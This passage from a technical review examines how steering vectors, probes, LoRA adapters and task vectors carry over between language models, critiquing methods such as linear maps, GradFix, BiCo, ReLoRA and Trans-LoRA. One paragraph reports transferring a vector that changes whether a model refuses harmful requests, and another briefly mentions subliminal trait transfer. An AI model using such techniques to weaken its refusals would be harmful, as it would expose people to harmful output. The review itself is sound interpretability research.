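| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 31 | 1 | 24 | 0 |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly in both directions, although the small-to-large Gemma hybrid had the largest relative increase in loss of any pair. The Czech and Bulgarian vectors almost completely failed to transfer. A hybrid's quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular vector will transfer.

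The failures must come from the map's errors on the translated sentences, not from the recipient's readout. Both models processed the same sentences, and each native vector was a mean difference, so a map that was exact on those sentences would have made the transferred Bulgarian vector identical to the native one. It would then have produced 31% Bulgarian in the 2B model instead of 1%. Chen and colleagues also found that languages more common in web text transferred better, as expected if the map was trained on too little text in the others.

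The same argument applies to the odd French result. The 9B model's own vector produced French in only 9% of answers, but the vector carried over from the 2B model produced it in 69%. An exact map would have given 9% again, so the map's errors seem to have improved the vector, perhaps by dropping a component that interfered with steering. Alternatively, something may have gone wrong in a batch of runs with the 9B model's native vectors. The nine languages whose native vectors worked in 9% or fewer of answers are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), while the other eleven all reached at least 17%. That would be a strange coincidence if it reflected the languages themselves.

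Among the eleven languages outside that batch, only the German and Spanish vectors kept more than half of the native effect when carried from the 2B model to the 9B model. Averaged over all 20 languages, the effect is 22% for the carried vectors and 32% for the native ones, a retention of about 0.7 that hides the lower retention in the other nine.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors, and the transferred vector never beat the native one. Chen and colleagues suspect the map worked poorly on the special tokens that mark chat turns, since these don't occur in the web text used to train it. The vectors were also noisy, because some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples.

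Probes did better. On average across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model as one trained on that model directly.

Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of features a map preserves. They took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and had another model rewrite sentences, changing the content but keeping the structure. They classed features that were active in every version as structural, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. Structural features kept their role in the larger model fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The language vectors show a similar split.

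### Refusal and multiple-choice questions

Bello and colleagues report more consistent success between the same two sizes of Gemma-2. They fitted maps on 10 million tokens of mostly general text, adding conversations for the instruction-tuned models. They tested the maps by transferring a vector that affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the transferred vector had about the same effect as the native one in both directions. Each point on their curves averages only 15 samples, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

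Bello and colleagues' other test used the multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues. For each question, they calculated the gap between the two answers' scores, once after steering with the native vector and once after steering with the carried one. The two sets of gaps were highly correlated in most tasks. However, the gaps already vary a lot between questions before steering, and both sets share that variation. If the native vector raised every gap by the same amount and the carried vector did nothing, the correlation would be perfect. They also report low squared errors, which are more informative, but only when compared with the size of the native effect.

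Another oddity of their method is that it transfers a vector v as Mv + b, including the offset b that the steering rule leaves out. Every transferred vector therefore contains the same extra component, whatever the trait. This hardly matters if b is small beside Mv, but a large b would make vectors for unrelated traits push the recipient in similar directions. Steering the recipient with b alone would be a simple way to check this.

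Other researchers have had less success with linear maps. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) got mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, trained on the same data they used to compute their steering vectors. It's unclear whether the difference in results comes from the models, the behaviours or the text used for fitting.

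### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Models of different sizes in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so transfer between families is a harder test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested all six ordered pairs of its three models on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the models read true and false answers to questions that often mislead people, and the paper measured steering by the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, the models read positive and negative reviews, and the paper measured steering by the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

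The study didn't use the same direction for probing and steering, because different directions work best. A mean difference ignores how much texts of the same class vary. A good probe corrects for this by giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and λ controls the strength of the correction. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of v. In all three models, the best probes had a fairly small λ, and the best steering vectors were closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as well as the mean difference at the same level of side effects.

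The researchers therefore used the probe rule to translate the best kind of probe and the steering rule to translate the mean difference. They judged each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so they subtracted 0.5 before dividing by the native result.

| Donor and recipient | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
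|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes kept 81–91% of the native performance, and steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect. The probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases. The pattern was the same for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question. Probes kept 89–96% of the native performance, while vectors that make the model say it doesn't know kept 30–79% of their effect on uncertain wrong answers.

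Every steering vector in the table had some of the intended effect when translated to a model from another family, even though the map was fitted without examples of the concept. This is the best evidence so far that separately trained models represent such concepts in linearly related ways. The evidence for a difference between probes and steering vectors is weaker.

The researchers decided before the experiment to call retention strong if it was at least 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.5. Only Llama to Gemma on truthfulness had strong retention for the probe and weak retention for the steering vector. Both transferred strongly for two model pairs on sentiment. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they aren't independent.

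The two kinds of retention aren't quite comparable either. The native probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, so close to the maximum that a probe can get noticeably worse with little change in its score. A probe in this range that loses a third of its d′, a measure of the separation between classes, still keeps about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65–79% of their separation and retained more than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases.

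The researchers conclude that the three models are more alike in where a probe can detect a concept than in where steering can change it, though they accept that errors in the maps may explain part of the steering loss. The tables support an even more cautious conclusion. As with the language vectors, an exact map would give a steering retention of 1 however the recipient's later layers worked. A value of 0.6 therefore shows that the carried vector points in a different direction from the native one, in a way that affects behaviour, but not that the two models use the same direction differently.

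The maps were far from exact, especially on the concept texts, where they explained less than half of the variation in the recipient's activations. But a map's overall fit is a poor predictor of how well it transfers any single direction. For truthfulness, Llama to Gemma had the best fit on the concept texts but the lowest steering retention, while Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit and the highest retention.

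Cosine similarity with the native vector can be just as misleading. In the two sentiment pairs with Gemma as the recipient, the cosine was −0.17 and −0.02, but the carried vectors had 72% and 70% of the native effect. This can happen when the vectors differ mainly in components that don't affect sentiment. Suppose each vector has two components and only the first affects sentiment. If the native vector is (1, 3) and the carried one is (1, −0.5), their cosine is −0.14, but they have the same effect on sentiment. Gemma's native vector seems to have large irrelevant components, because it separates positive from negative reviews poorly when used as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.63.

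If irrelevant components are part of the problem, a vector partly corrected for variation within the classes might transfer better than the plain mean difference. For sentiment, a moderately corrected vector outperformed the transferred mean difference in all six pairs. In two of them, it also outperformed the recipient's own mean difference, with 1.10 and 1.20 times its effect. For truthfulness, it outperformed the transferred mean difference in only two of six pairs. The correction also improved native steering for sentiment, so its benefit isn't limited to transfer.

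### Choosing inputs to fit the map

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, changed the inputs used to fit the map while keeping the vectors and models the same. In three vision-language models, which process both images and text, they computed vectors for six emotions, mostly by comparing average activations on photographs of faces. They then added these vectors while a model classified the emotion in a new photograph.

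Steering Qwen3-VL with its own vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average. Vectors copied unchanged from another model, Ministral-3, had almost no effect. This would be expected if the two models' coordinates were unrelated, and the cosine similarity between their vectors was close to zero.

Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet. The carried vectors now raised the log-probability by 3.33, a retention of 0.67. With a rotation fitted on 3,000 faces with neutral expressions, the increase was 4.11, a retention of 0.83. The donor's vectors and the recipient's later layers were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the rotation. Even neutral faces presumably provide more information than general photographs about the directions that distinguish facial expressions.

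Adding the vectors also lowered the probability of the competing emotions, and subtracting the vectors reversed both effects. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to have these opposite effects. The maps fitted on images also worked for vectors computed from written stories. Xing and colleagues limit the story result to pairs that include Ministral-3, so mapping may not help with story vectors between the other two models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

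They also rotated the vectors from all three models into common coordinates and averaged them across models and sources. Mapped back to Qwen3-VL, the averaged vectors steered about as well as its native ones. The averaged vectors also worked in two sizes of Gemma-3 that were not used in the averaging. Averaging probably removes some of the noise and model-specific material in each vector, which would help explain how a transferred vector can steer as well as a native one.

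### Mapping several layers together

Part of the loss between families may come from the choice of layers. A concept that one model computes in a single layer may develop over several layers in another, and then no layer is an exact counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a map learn which layers to combine. To predict layer i of the recipient, it first takes a weighted average of all the donor's layers:

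h̃ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(x) hⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ depend on the input x and add up to 1 for each i. A matrix shared by all layers and a small nonlinear network then convert h̃ᵢ to the recipient's coordinates.

Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about a thousand conversations. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth but spread over several neighbouring layers. Keeping only the strongest donor layer for each recipient layer made the maps much worse. This comparison is a little unfair, since those maps had been trained to use many layers. A better comparison is with maps trained from the start to use one layer at the same relative depth.

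Compared with these, the benefit depended on the measure. For maps from smaller to larger models, Sudakov and colleagues checked how often the real activation nearest to a predicted one came from the same prompt, and this rose from 69% to 81%. A score based on the five most likely next tokens rose only from 0.435 to 0.449. Most of the improvement in matching activations therefore seems to have little effect on how the later layers process them.

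Transferred probes that predict whether a model's answer will be wrong also improved modestly. In pairs of similar size, the AUROC rose from 0.646 to 0.683, but when the map went from the larger model to the smaller one, it rose only from 0.654 to 0.658. Refusal vectors had a larger effect with the many-layer maps than with the alternatives. Activation matching improved most between model families, where a fixed pairing of layers is least plausible. Pairs involving Gemma had the worst alignment overall.

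Sudakov and colleagues steer a model by mapping its activation into the other model's coordinates, adding the vector there and mapping the change back. With a nonlinear map, the change depends on the prompt, so the method no longer adds one fixed vector. This may well be more useful in practice, but its success is weaker evidence that the two models represent a concept along matching directions.

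### Separating a bad map from a different readout

When a translated vector fails, the most informative next step is to refit the map on text about the same subject. For sentiment, this means unlabelled reviews that were not used to compute the vector. The neutral faces in Xing and colleagues' experiment are a small version of this test. If retention rises towards 1, the original map was the problem. If the new map still predicts the recipient's activations poorly despite plenty of data, the models may represent reviews too differently for any linear map to fit.

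Neither result would say much about the readout, because a perfect map turns one mean difference into the other. Detecting a difference in readout requires comparing the two models' responses to the same change. With a map that is accurate on the relevant texts, the researcher could add v to the donor and Mv to the recipient, in small amounts, and measure the same score in both:

donor's response ≈ ∇s(h)·v

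recipient's response ≈ ∇s′(k)·Mv

Here s and s′ are the two models' scores for the same output, such as the log-odds of a positive word. If Mv matches the native mean difference but the responses differ, the two models' later layers use the direction differently. Mv should not be rescaled in this test, because that would change the recipient's response. Steering retention doesn't compare the two models, because both of its numbers come from the recipient.

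A sharper test would use vectors optimised for their effect on behaviour, because these can exploit details of the donor's readout that a mean difference averages out. The researcher could optimise a vector in each model, then translate the donor's vector into the recipient. If translated mean differences work almost perfectly but translated optimised vectors fail, the map between the models is good and their readouts differ.

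Murphy and Brostow's Jacobian-based directions come closest to measuring the readout directly, because they are averaged gradients. As described earlier, they agree only partly across model families, which suggests that readouts differ somewhat. But each direction concerns a single word, so it's unclear how much the result applies to traits such as truthfulness.

### Whether an ability can move with a vector

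Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Master Key Hypothesis* that aligning linear subspaces can transfer capabilities between models. If a transferred vector makes a weak model solve more mathematics problems, it may have brought a new ability from the donor, or it may have made the recipient use an ability it already had, for instance by getting it to write out its working. The latter seems much more likely for a single vector, because a few thousand numbers, added in the same way to every prompt, could easily trigger an existing habit but are unlikely to encode a method of solving problems.

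Some gains from steering may not depend on the vector's direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested questions that a model got wrong in its standard answer but right in at least one of five random samples. Steering towards "I don't know" made 11% of Llama's standard answers to these questions correct, compared with 6% for a random vector. In Gemma, the real vector corrected 3% and the random one 9%. There were only 71 questions for Llama and 35 for Gemma, but the results illustrate how almost any change to a model's activations can correct an answer that was only narrowly wrong.

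A test of the stronger claim would start by sampling many unsteered answers from the recipient and setting aside every problem it solved at least once, to leave those it almost never solves alone. Five samples wouldn't be enough, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails five times in a row in 77% of cases. It fails 100 times in a row in only about 0.6%. The researcher would then steer the recipient on the remaining problems with the carried vector, a random vector and a native vector for the same habit, each applied separately. If the native vector helps just as much as the carried one, the donor contributed nothing that the recipient lacked. Only an improvement specific to the carried vector would suggest that an ability had moved.

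## Re-expressing adapters and weight updates for another base model

Unlike a steering vector, an adapter or task vector makes a change that depends on the input, so it could plausibly encode a skill as well as a habit. When a developer updates a base model, adapters trained on the old version may stop working properly and need retraining. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

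### Attaching an old adapter to an updated model

Attaching the old adapter to the new model unchanged takes the least compute. Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and an adapter trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They continued the base model's pretraining on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, and tried the old adapter after each stage.

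The adapter always did worse on an updated model than on the original base model, but better than the updated model with no adapter. Xu and colleagues give these results only in a chart. The smallest drop in performance came after the news articles, even though that model had been updated for the longest. They suggest that news is closer to the text Llama originally learned from, in which case the kind of update matters more than the amount. However, each stage continued from the one before, so the news articles may have undone some of the earlier changes. Training four separate copies of the base model, each on one kind of text, would give a cleaner comparison.

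Outperforming the model with no adapter is also a weak test. In the later experiments, the original Llama scored 26.2% on MMLU without an adapter, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An adapter that only taught the model to reply in the expected format might score higher. Attaching an adapter trained on a different multiple-choice task would show how much of the benefit is specific to MMLU.

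The old adapter may also need a different strength. Xu and colleagues searched for the best starting point for retraining by mixing the old adapter with a compressed copy of the base model's update. In all 18 combinations of task and update, the best mixture multiplied the old adapter by between 1.4 and 1.9. They think the increase compensates for the change in the base model. But they didn't run the same search on the original model, where a stronger adapter might have helped too.

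These base models are closely related, like the pairs used for transplanting whole modules, so their coordinates should still mostly match. The coordinates of two separately trained base models can't be assumed to match. Trans-LoRA and similar methods avoid this problem by retraining the adapter on generated data. The alternative is to translate the existing update into the new model's coordinates.

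### The change of coordinates for a weight update

A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, and an update ΔW adds ΔW x to that output. Suppose the recipient's matching input is x′ = Px, and that a second map, Q, converts the donor's outputs into the recipient's coordinates. To have the same effect, the recipient's update must add Q ΔW x. Since x = P⁻¹x′, this equals Q ΔW P⁻¹x′, and so

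ΔW′ = Q ΔW P⁻¹

For a LoRA adapter, ΔW = BA, and the translated adapter is (QB)(AP⁻¹). Each row of A measures something about the input, as a probe does, so the rows transfer by the probe rule. The columns of B are directions added to the output, like steering vectors, and transfer by the steering rule.

The earlier two-number example shows what each map does. In the donor, English texts average (1, 2) and French texts average (4, 1), where the first number is the French score. Suppose an adapter multiplies (3, −1) by the second number and adds the result. It shifts the average English text by (6, −2) and the average French text, which needs a smaller shift, by (3, −1).

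In the recipient, whose activations are rotated by 90 degrees, English texts average (−2, 1) and French texts average (−1, 4). The French score is the second number. The correctly translated adapter multiplies (1, 3) by the negative of the first number and adds the result to the activation. This moves English text by (2, 6) and French text by (1, 3), so the French score rises by 6 for English text and 3 for French text, as in the donor.

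If a researcher translates only the output side, the adapter still reads the second number. It then adds one copy of (1, 3) to English text, half the right amount, and four copies to French text, four times the right amount. If the researcher translates only the input side, the adapter adds the right number of copies of the wrong vector. English text moves by (6, −2), which lowers the French score by 2 instead of raising it by 6.

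A steering vector needs only the output map, at one layer, because the researcher decides when to add it. An adapter needs both the input and output maps for every matrix it changes. Some of these matrices read from or write to coordinates inside a module, such as the neurons of an MLP, so a map for the residual stream isn't enough. Errors in the input and output maps also compound. If an update reads one direction and writes one direction, and each translated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct one, the translated update has a similarity of 0.64. An error in an early layer also changes the inputs to every later part of the adapter.

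### Matching neurons and attention heads

MLP neurons can mostly be reordered but not rotated, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. This suggests translating an update by matching the donor's neurons to the recipient's. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) does this with TransFusion, a method that needs both base models' weights but no data.

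TransFusion pairs units whose weights are most similar. In attention layers, reordering all the units together could mix parts of different heads, so the method first pairs whole heads and then pairs the units within them. It matches heads by comparing the singular values of their matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units. It also makes the two terms of each residual sum use the same order. The reordering leaves the donor's function unchanged, and the researchers apply it to the task vector before adding the vector to the recipient.

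They tested it on image classification with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names. The donor and recipient had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding the donor's task vector unchanged lowered the recipient's accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points across four tasks, including a drop of 22 points on house numbers. The reordered vector raised average accuracy by 2.5 points. On an unrelated image set, the reordered vector changed the recipient's accuracy by at most half a point, whereas the unchanged vector lowered it by up to 16 points.

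Rinaldi and colleagues don't report results for fine-tuning the recipient directly, but the 2.5-point gain is probably a small part of what that would achieve. The recipient started between 43% and 49% on the four tasks, and the fine-tuned donor scored well above 95% on three of them. One likely reason for the small gain is that the two residual streams can differ by any rotation, and a reordering may not come close to the right one.

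LoRA-X, ProLoRA and Cross-LoRA, all from 2025, use subspace projection, which keeps only the part of an update that lies along selected directions. A method that takes those directions from the base models' weights needs no task data either. However, a projection can only remove parts of an update. In the example with French text, both coordinates matter in the recipient, so projecting onto the recipient's main directions would leave the donor's adapter unchanged and still wrong. Projection can help between separately trained models only if something else has aligned their coordinates.

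### Rotations trained on the task

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, allow any rotation, but they learn it from the task itself. They worked with two CLIP image models of the same size, one pretrained on 100 million images from YFCC100M and one on LAION-400M. For each weight matrix they used

ΔW′ = UᵀΔW U

and trained U to make the recipient classify 100 labelled images per task correctly, with a penalty to keep U close to a rotation.

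The recipient averaged 51.8% across eight tasks, 51.5% with the donor's updates added unchanged, and 71.9% with the trained rotations. A LoRA version rose from 51.9% to 69.9%. But fine-tuning the recipient directly on the same images, without a donor, gave 72.9%.

The labelled images could therefore account for the whole gain, as they could with task-trained stitching layers. If an update reads one direction and writes one direction, U can turn it into any other update of the same size with the same angle between those directions, whatever the donor had learned. A rotation for this model's 768-by-768 matrices has 294,528 free parameters, about half as many as the matrix has entries. Kawamoto and colleagues present the method as a way to keep tasks modular, and it may well be useful for that. To show that it transfers anything, they would have to train the same rotations on a random update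 with the same singular values and get a worse result.

The formula gives another reason to doubt that U is a change of coordinates, because it uses the same rotation for the input and the output. An attention head's query matrix maps from the residual stream's coordinates to the head's internal coordinates, and nothing makes these two sets of coordinates differ between models by the same rotation.

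### Masking with the recipient's gradient

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, don't fit a map at all. Their method, GradFix, uses a few labelled examples to find out whether increasing or decreasing each of the recipient's weights would reduce its error on the task. With gᵢ for the gradient of the recipient's loss and τᵢ for the donor's change to weight i, the transferred change is

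δᵢ = α τᵢ if τᵢ and −gᵢ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The multiplier α sets the strength, and each sign is the one that most of the examples give. Suppose the donor's changes to three weights are (2, −1, 3), and the recipient's gradient indicates that the first two weights should increase and the third should decrease. The mask then keeps only the first change, giving (2, 0, 0).

For a small α, the loss changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, and no term in this sum can be positive. Rinaldi and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the transferred update reduces the loss, to first order. That's correct, but it would also be true if τ were replaced with random numbers, so it doesn't show that the donor contributes anything.

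In the GradFix experiments on the smaller of two CLIP models, the recipient's accuracy averaged 54.4% on five tasks, and adding the donor's vector unchanged gave 54.8%. GradFix with one labelled image per class gave 64.5%, compared with 94.7% for full native fine-tuning, a retention of 0.25. Fine-tuning the recipient on the same few images gave 59.9%. Applying GradFix's mask to random numbers with the same average and spread as the donor's vector gave only 54.8%, and applying a random mask to the real vector gave 54.5%.

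The donor's vector therefore does better than a random one, which has not been shown for the other methods. Another result makes the donor's contribution less clear. In a variant called sign forcing, they kept the size of each of the donor's changes but took every sign from the recipient's gradient, which gives (2, 1, −3) in the three-weight example. Accuracy was 64.2%, almost the same as with the ordinary mask. So the donor's signs hardly mattered, and its main contribution was the pattern of large and small changes.

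This pattern could be coarse. Fine-tuning might always change some layers more than others, and random numbers drawn with one overall spread would not reproduce even that. A better control would shuffle the donor's changes within each weight matrix, which would preserve the overall size of each matrix's change but not which weights changed by how much. If the shuffled vector worked as well as the real one, the donor would have supplied little more than a learning rate for each matrix. A task vector from a different task would be another useful control.

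The benefit also shrinks with more labels. With 50 images per class, ordinary fine-tuning of the larger CLIP model reached 75.3% and GradFix reached 74.3%. In a language experiment, Rinaldi and colleagues transferred updates from a T5 model to FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned variant. With 50 examples per class, the transfer raised average accuracy on five tasks from 43.5% to 58.5%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached 42.3%, and full fine-tuning reached 89.4%.

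### Rotations from activations and gradients

A method from 2026 fits separate maps for the two sides of each matrix. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, start from how fine-tuning produces an update. Each step of gradient descent changes a matrix by the product of its input x and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its output. Over the whole of fine-tuning,

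ΔW = −Σ ηₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. They run both base models on a small set of labelled examples and fit one rotation, R, to match the inputs and another, S, to match the gradients. The translated update is

ΔW′ = S ΔW Rᵀ

This method, called BiCo, doesn't train anything on the task, but it needs labels to compute the gradients. The sum is only approximate in practice, because the researchers fine-tuned with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

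BiCo's formula matches the change of coordinates derived above only because R and S are rotations. Suppose the recipient's input is a single number, always twice as large as the donor's. We must halve the donor's weight change for it to have the same effect in the recipient. Gradient descent in the recipient would have doubled it, because the step is proportional to the input. For a rotation, both approaches give the same weight change.

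The gradients used on the output side depend on the recipient's readout, so S matches directions by their effect on the loss as well as by where the activations lie. Son and colleagues compared this with other choices for two CLIP models of the same size, using 100 labelled images per task. The recipient alone averaged 62.2%.

| Parts of the update translated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Input side only | 61.2 |
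| Output side only, using gradients | 70.5 |
| Both sides, using activations (an earlier method called THESEUS) | 69.0 |
| Both sides, using activations for the input and gradients for the output (BiCo) | 79.7 |

Translating both sides gained 17.5 points, far more than the sum of the two separate effects, as the formula predicts. The 10-point advantage over THESEUS suggests that matching activations misses something about how the later layers use them. The 8-point gain from translating only the output side is harder to explain. Son and colleagues found almost no similarity between the two models' input activations before alignment, so an update that still uses the donor's input coordinates should help little.

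BiCo can also join models of different widths. When the models differ in depth, it pairs layers by relative position, so a deeper recipient uses some of the donor's layers more than once. The next table gives each method's average accuracy on the same eight image tasks. Son and colleagues ran the first five comparisons, and Kawamoto and colleagues ran the last. Where the shapes differed, the "unchanged" update was padded with zeros.

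| Method and recipient | Labelled images | Recipient alone | Unchanged update | Translated update | Native fine-tuning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, same size | None | 62.2 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 92.9 | 0.05 |
| GradFix, same size | 1 per class | 62.2 | 54.2 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 0.26 |
| BiCo, same size | 1 per class | 62.2 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 0.43 |
| BiCo, wider | 100 per task | 57.7 | 53.8 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 0.54 |
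| BiCo, wider and deeper | 100 per task | 73.0 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 0.47 |
| Trained rotations, same size | 100 per task | 51.8 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 72.9 (same images only) | 0.95 |

The retention of 0.95 isn't comparable with the others because its native model was trained on only 100 images per task. For the wider and deeper recipient, Son and colleagues report an average of 70.3% without the update and a gain of 12.9 points, but their eight individual scores average 73.0%, which makes the gain 10.2 points.

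BiCo also moved updates between language models, from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. With 50 examples, the translated update raised the average accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's activations from 54.7% to 67.0% across five tasks. With 200 examples, the gain was only 5 points, from 71.1% to 76.1%.

BiCo includes no controls that use a random or shuffled update, or maps fitted on shuffled pairs. Its main baseline for learning from the labels alone is weak, because it takes only one step of fine-tuning on the same images. With five images per class and the wider recipient, one step reached 67.2% and BiCo reached 78.5%. More steps could narrow that gap considerably.

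Still, the labels are less likely to explain BiCo's gains than the trained rotations' gains, because BiCo does not adjust R and S to improve the recipient's answers.

Son and colleagues also fitted the two maps on 100 images from a single class. Training directly on those labels would mainly teach the recipient to predict that class, but the translated update still raised average accuracy in the wider model from 57.7% to 66.0%. With randomly chosen images, accuracy reached 76.5%. The gain therefore probably comes partly from the donor's update, and the maps are better when the images are more representative, as with translated steering vectors.

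### Whether updates for the same task resemble each other

If two base models learned a task in the same way, their updates would differ only by the change of coordinates. The GradFix experiments seem to offer a test of this, because Rinaldi and colleagues also fine-tuned the recipient natively and could use its task vector as a reference. Average accuracy was 85.7% when they kept only the donor's changes whose signs agreed with the native ones, and 92.9% when they kept all of the donor's changes but gave them the native signs. The second figure is close to the 94.7% from native fine-tuning.

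These figures are weak evidence that the donor's vector resembles the native one, because the native signs already contain much of the result of native fine-tuning. Even if the two vectors were unrelated, about half of their signs would agree by chance, and the mask would keep exactly those entries, so every remaining change would be in the same direction as in native fine-tuning. The 92.9% result does suggest that the exact sizes of the changes are not very important once the signs are right.

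Rinaldi and colleagues conclude instead that the sizes are specific to each model, because a mask that depends on the product of the donor's and the recipient's changes gave only 55.3%. The low result is more likely a problem of scale. They fine-tuned for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so a weight could move by roughly 0.02 at most. The product of two such changes is at most about 0.0004. The mask multiplies each of the donor's changes by approximately that number, which removes nearly the whole update whether or not the sizes match.

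BiCo gives better evidence of resemblance because its rotations recover about half of the native gain without any training on the task. Son and colleagues also found that the translated update brought the recipient's layer outputs closer to the natively fine-tuned model's than the other methods did, especially in later layers. A direct test would measure the cosine similarity between the translated and native updates and compare it with the similarity for updates from other tasks. Without that comparison, a high similarity could reflect changes that fine-tuning makes for any image task.

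### An old update as a starting point

An update that transfers poorly may still save time if training continues from it. This is a weaker claim, since further training can correct errors in the translation. Xu and colleagues tested it on updated versions of the same base model. They updated Llama-3.1-8B with a set of instruction examples, then trained adapters for six tasks from scratch, from the old adapter, and from their mixture of the old adapter and the base model's update.

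| Starting point | Average accuracy (%) | Total time for six tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 88.8 | 12,628 |
| Old adapter | 89.2 | 6,671 |
| ReLoRA's mixture | 89.9 | 5,437 |

Starting from the old adapter roughly halved the time, which accounted for most of the saving. The mixture, together with a training schedule that keeps the adapter near its starting point at first, added a smaller saving. The paper also reports other speedups, which are often larger but less reliable. For one task, Xu and colleagues report that ReLoRA reached a target accuracy 8.9 times faster than training from scratch, which took 255,328 seconds (about 4,255 minutes). But their table of total times lists only 2,791 minutes for training from scratch on that task.

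The small differences in accuracy may come from extra training, because the old adapter had already learned the task. Xu and colleagues made their updated base models by training a LoRA adapter of rank 64, so these models were probably closer to the original than a new commercial release would be. Starting from an adapter for an unrelated task would show whether the reduction in training depends on knowledge of the task or just on a better scale for the initial weights.

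There is less evidence for separately trained base models. In the TransFusion experiments, Rinaldi and colleagues used ten images per class to learn how strongly to apply the donor's update in each layer. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on average across four tasks with the reordered update and fell by 1.2 points with the unchanged one. The fall came mainly from a 16-point drop on house numbers, which is odd, because setting every strength to zero would have avoided it. The training may have overfitted or stopped too early. Full training adjusts far more than one number per layer, so it might bring even a badly translated update to the same accuracy as a well-translated one.

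## Teaching the behaviour again through generated data

Distillation avoids the problem of matching coordinates. The donor answers a set of prompts, and researchers train the recipient to reproduce the answers. Only text or output probabilities pass between the two networks, so they can differ in width, depth and vocabulary. But researchers also learn less about the networks' internals when the transfer succeeds, because training builds a new component in the recipient, which may have nothing in common with the donor's. For example, almost any language model could be trained to answer in French using another model's answers, even if the two represent French quite differently.

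Subliminal learning is an exception. In this form of distillation, the recipient acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, and the effect depends heavily on how similar the two networks are internally.

### Trans-LoRA

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for companies that host their clients' adapters but may not keep the clients' data. It needs only five examples per task. The recipient writes new questions similar to these examples, the donor answers them with its adapter attached, and a new adapter on the recipient learns from the answers.

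Questions written this way are less varied than real ones, so the method also filters them. While the original data is still available, the researchers train another adapter to distinguish real questions from ones the donor wrote. Later, they keep a question the recipient wrote only if this filter classifies it as real. The method can't transfer an old adapter if its original data was lost before anyone trained a filter.

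The table gives accuracy in per cent when the donor was Llama-2-7B.

| Tasks | Recipient | Donor with adapter | Recipient alone | Recipient after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 reasoning tasks | Llama-2-13B | 43.3 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| 27 reasoning tasks | Gemma-7B | 43.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| 57 exam subjects (MMLU) | Llama-2-13B | 45.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| 57 exam subjects (MMLU) | Gemma-7B | 45.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
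| Python problems | Llama-2-13B | 27.2 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| Python problems | Gemma-7B | 27.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| School mathematics | Llama-2-13B | 19.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| School mathematics | Gemma-7B | 19.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 |

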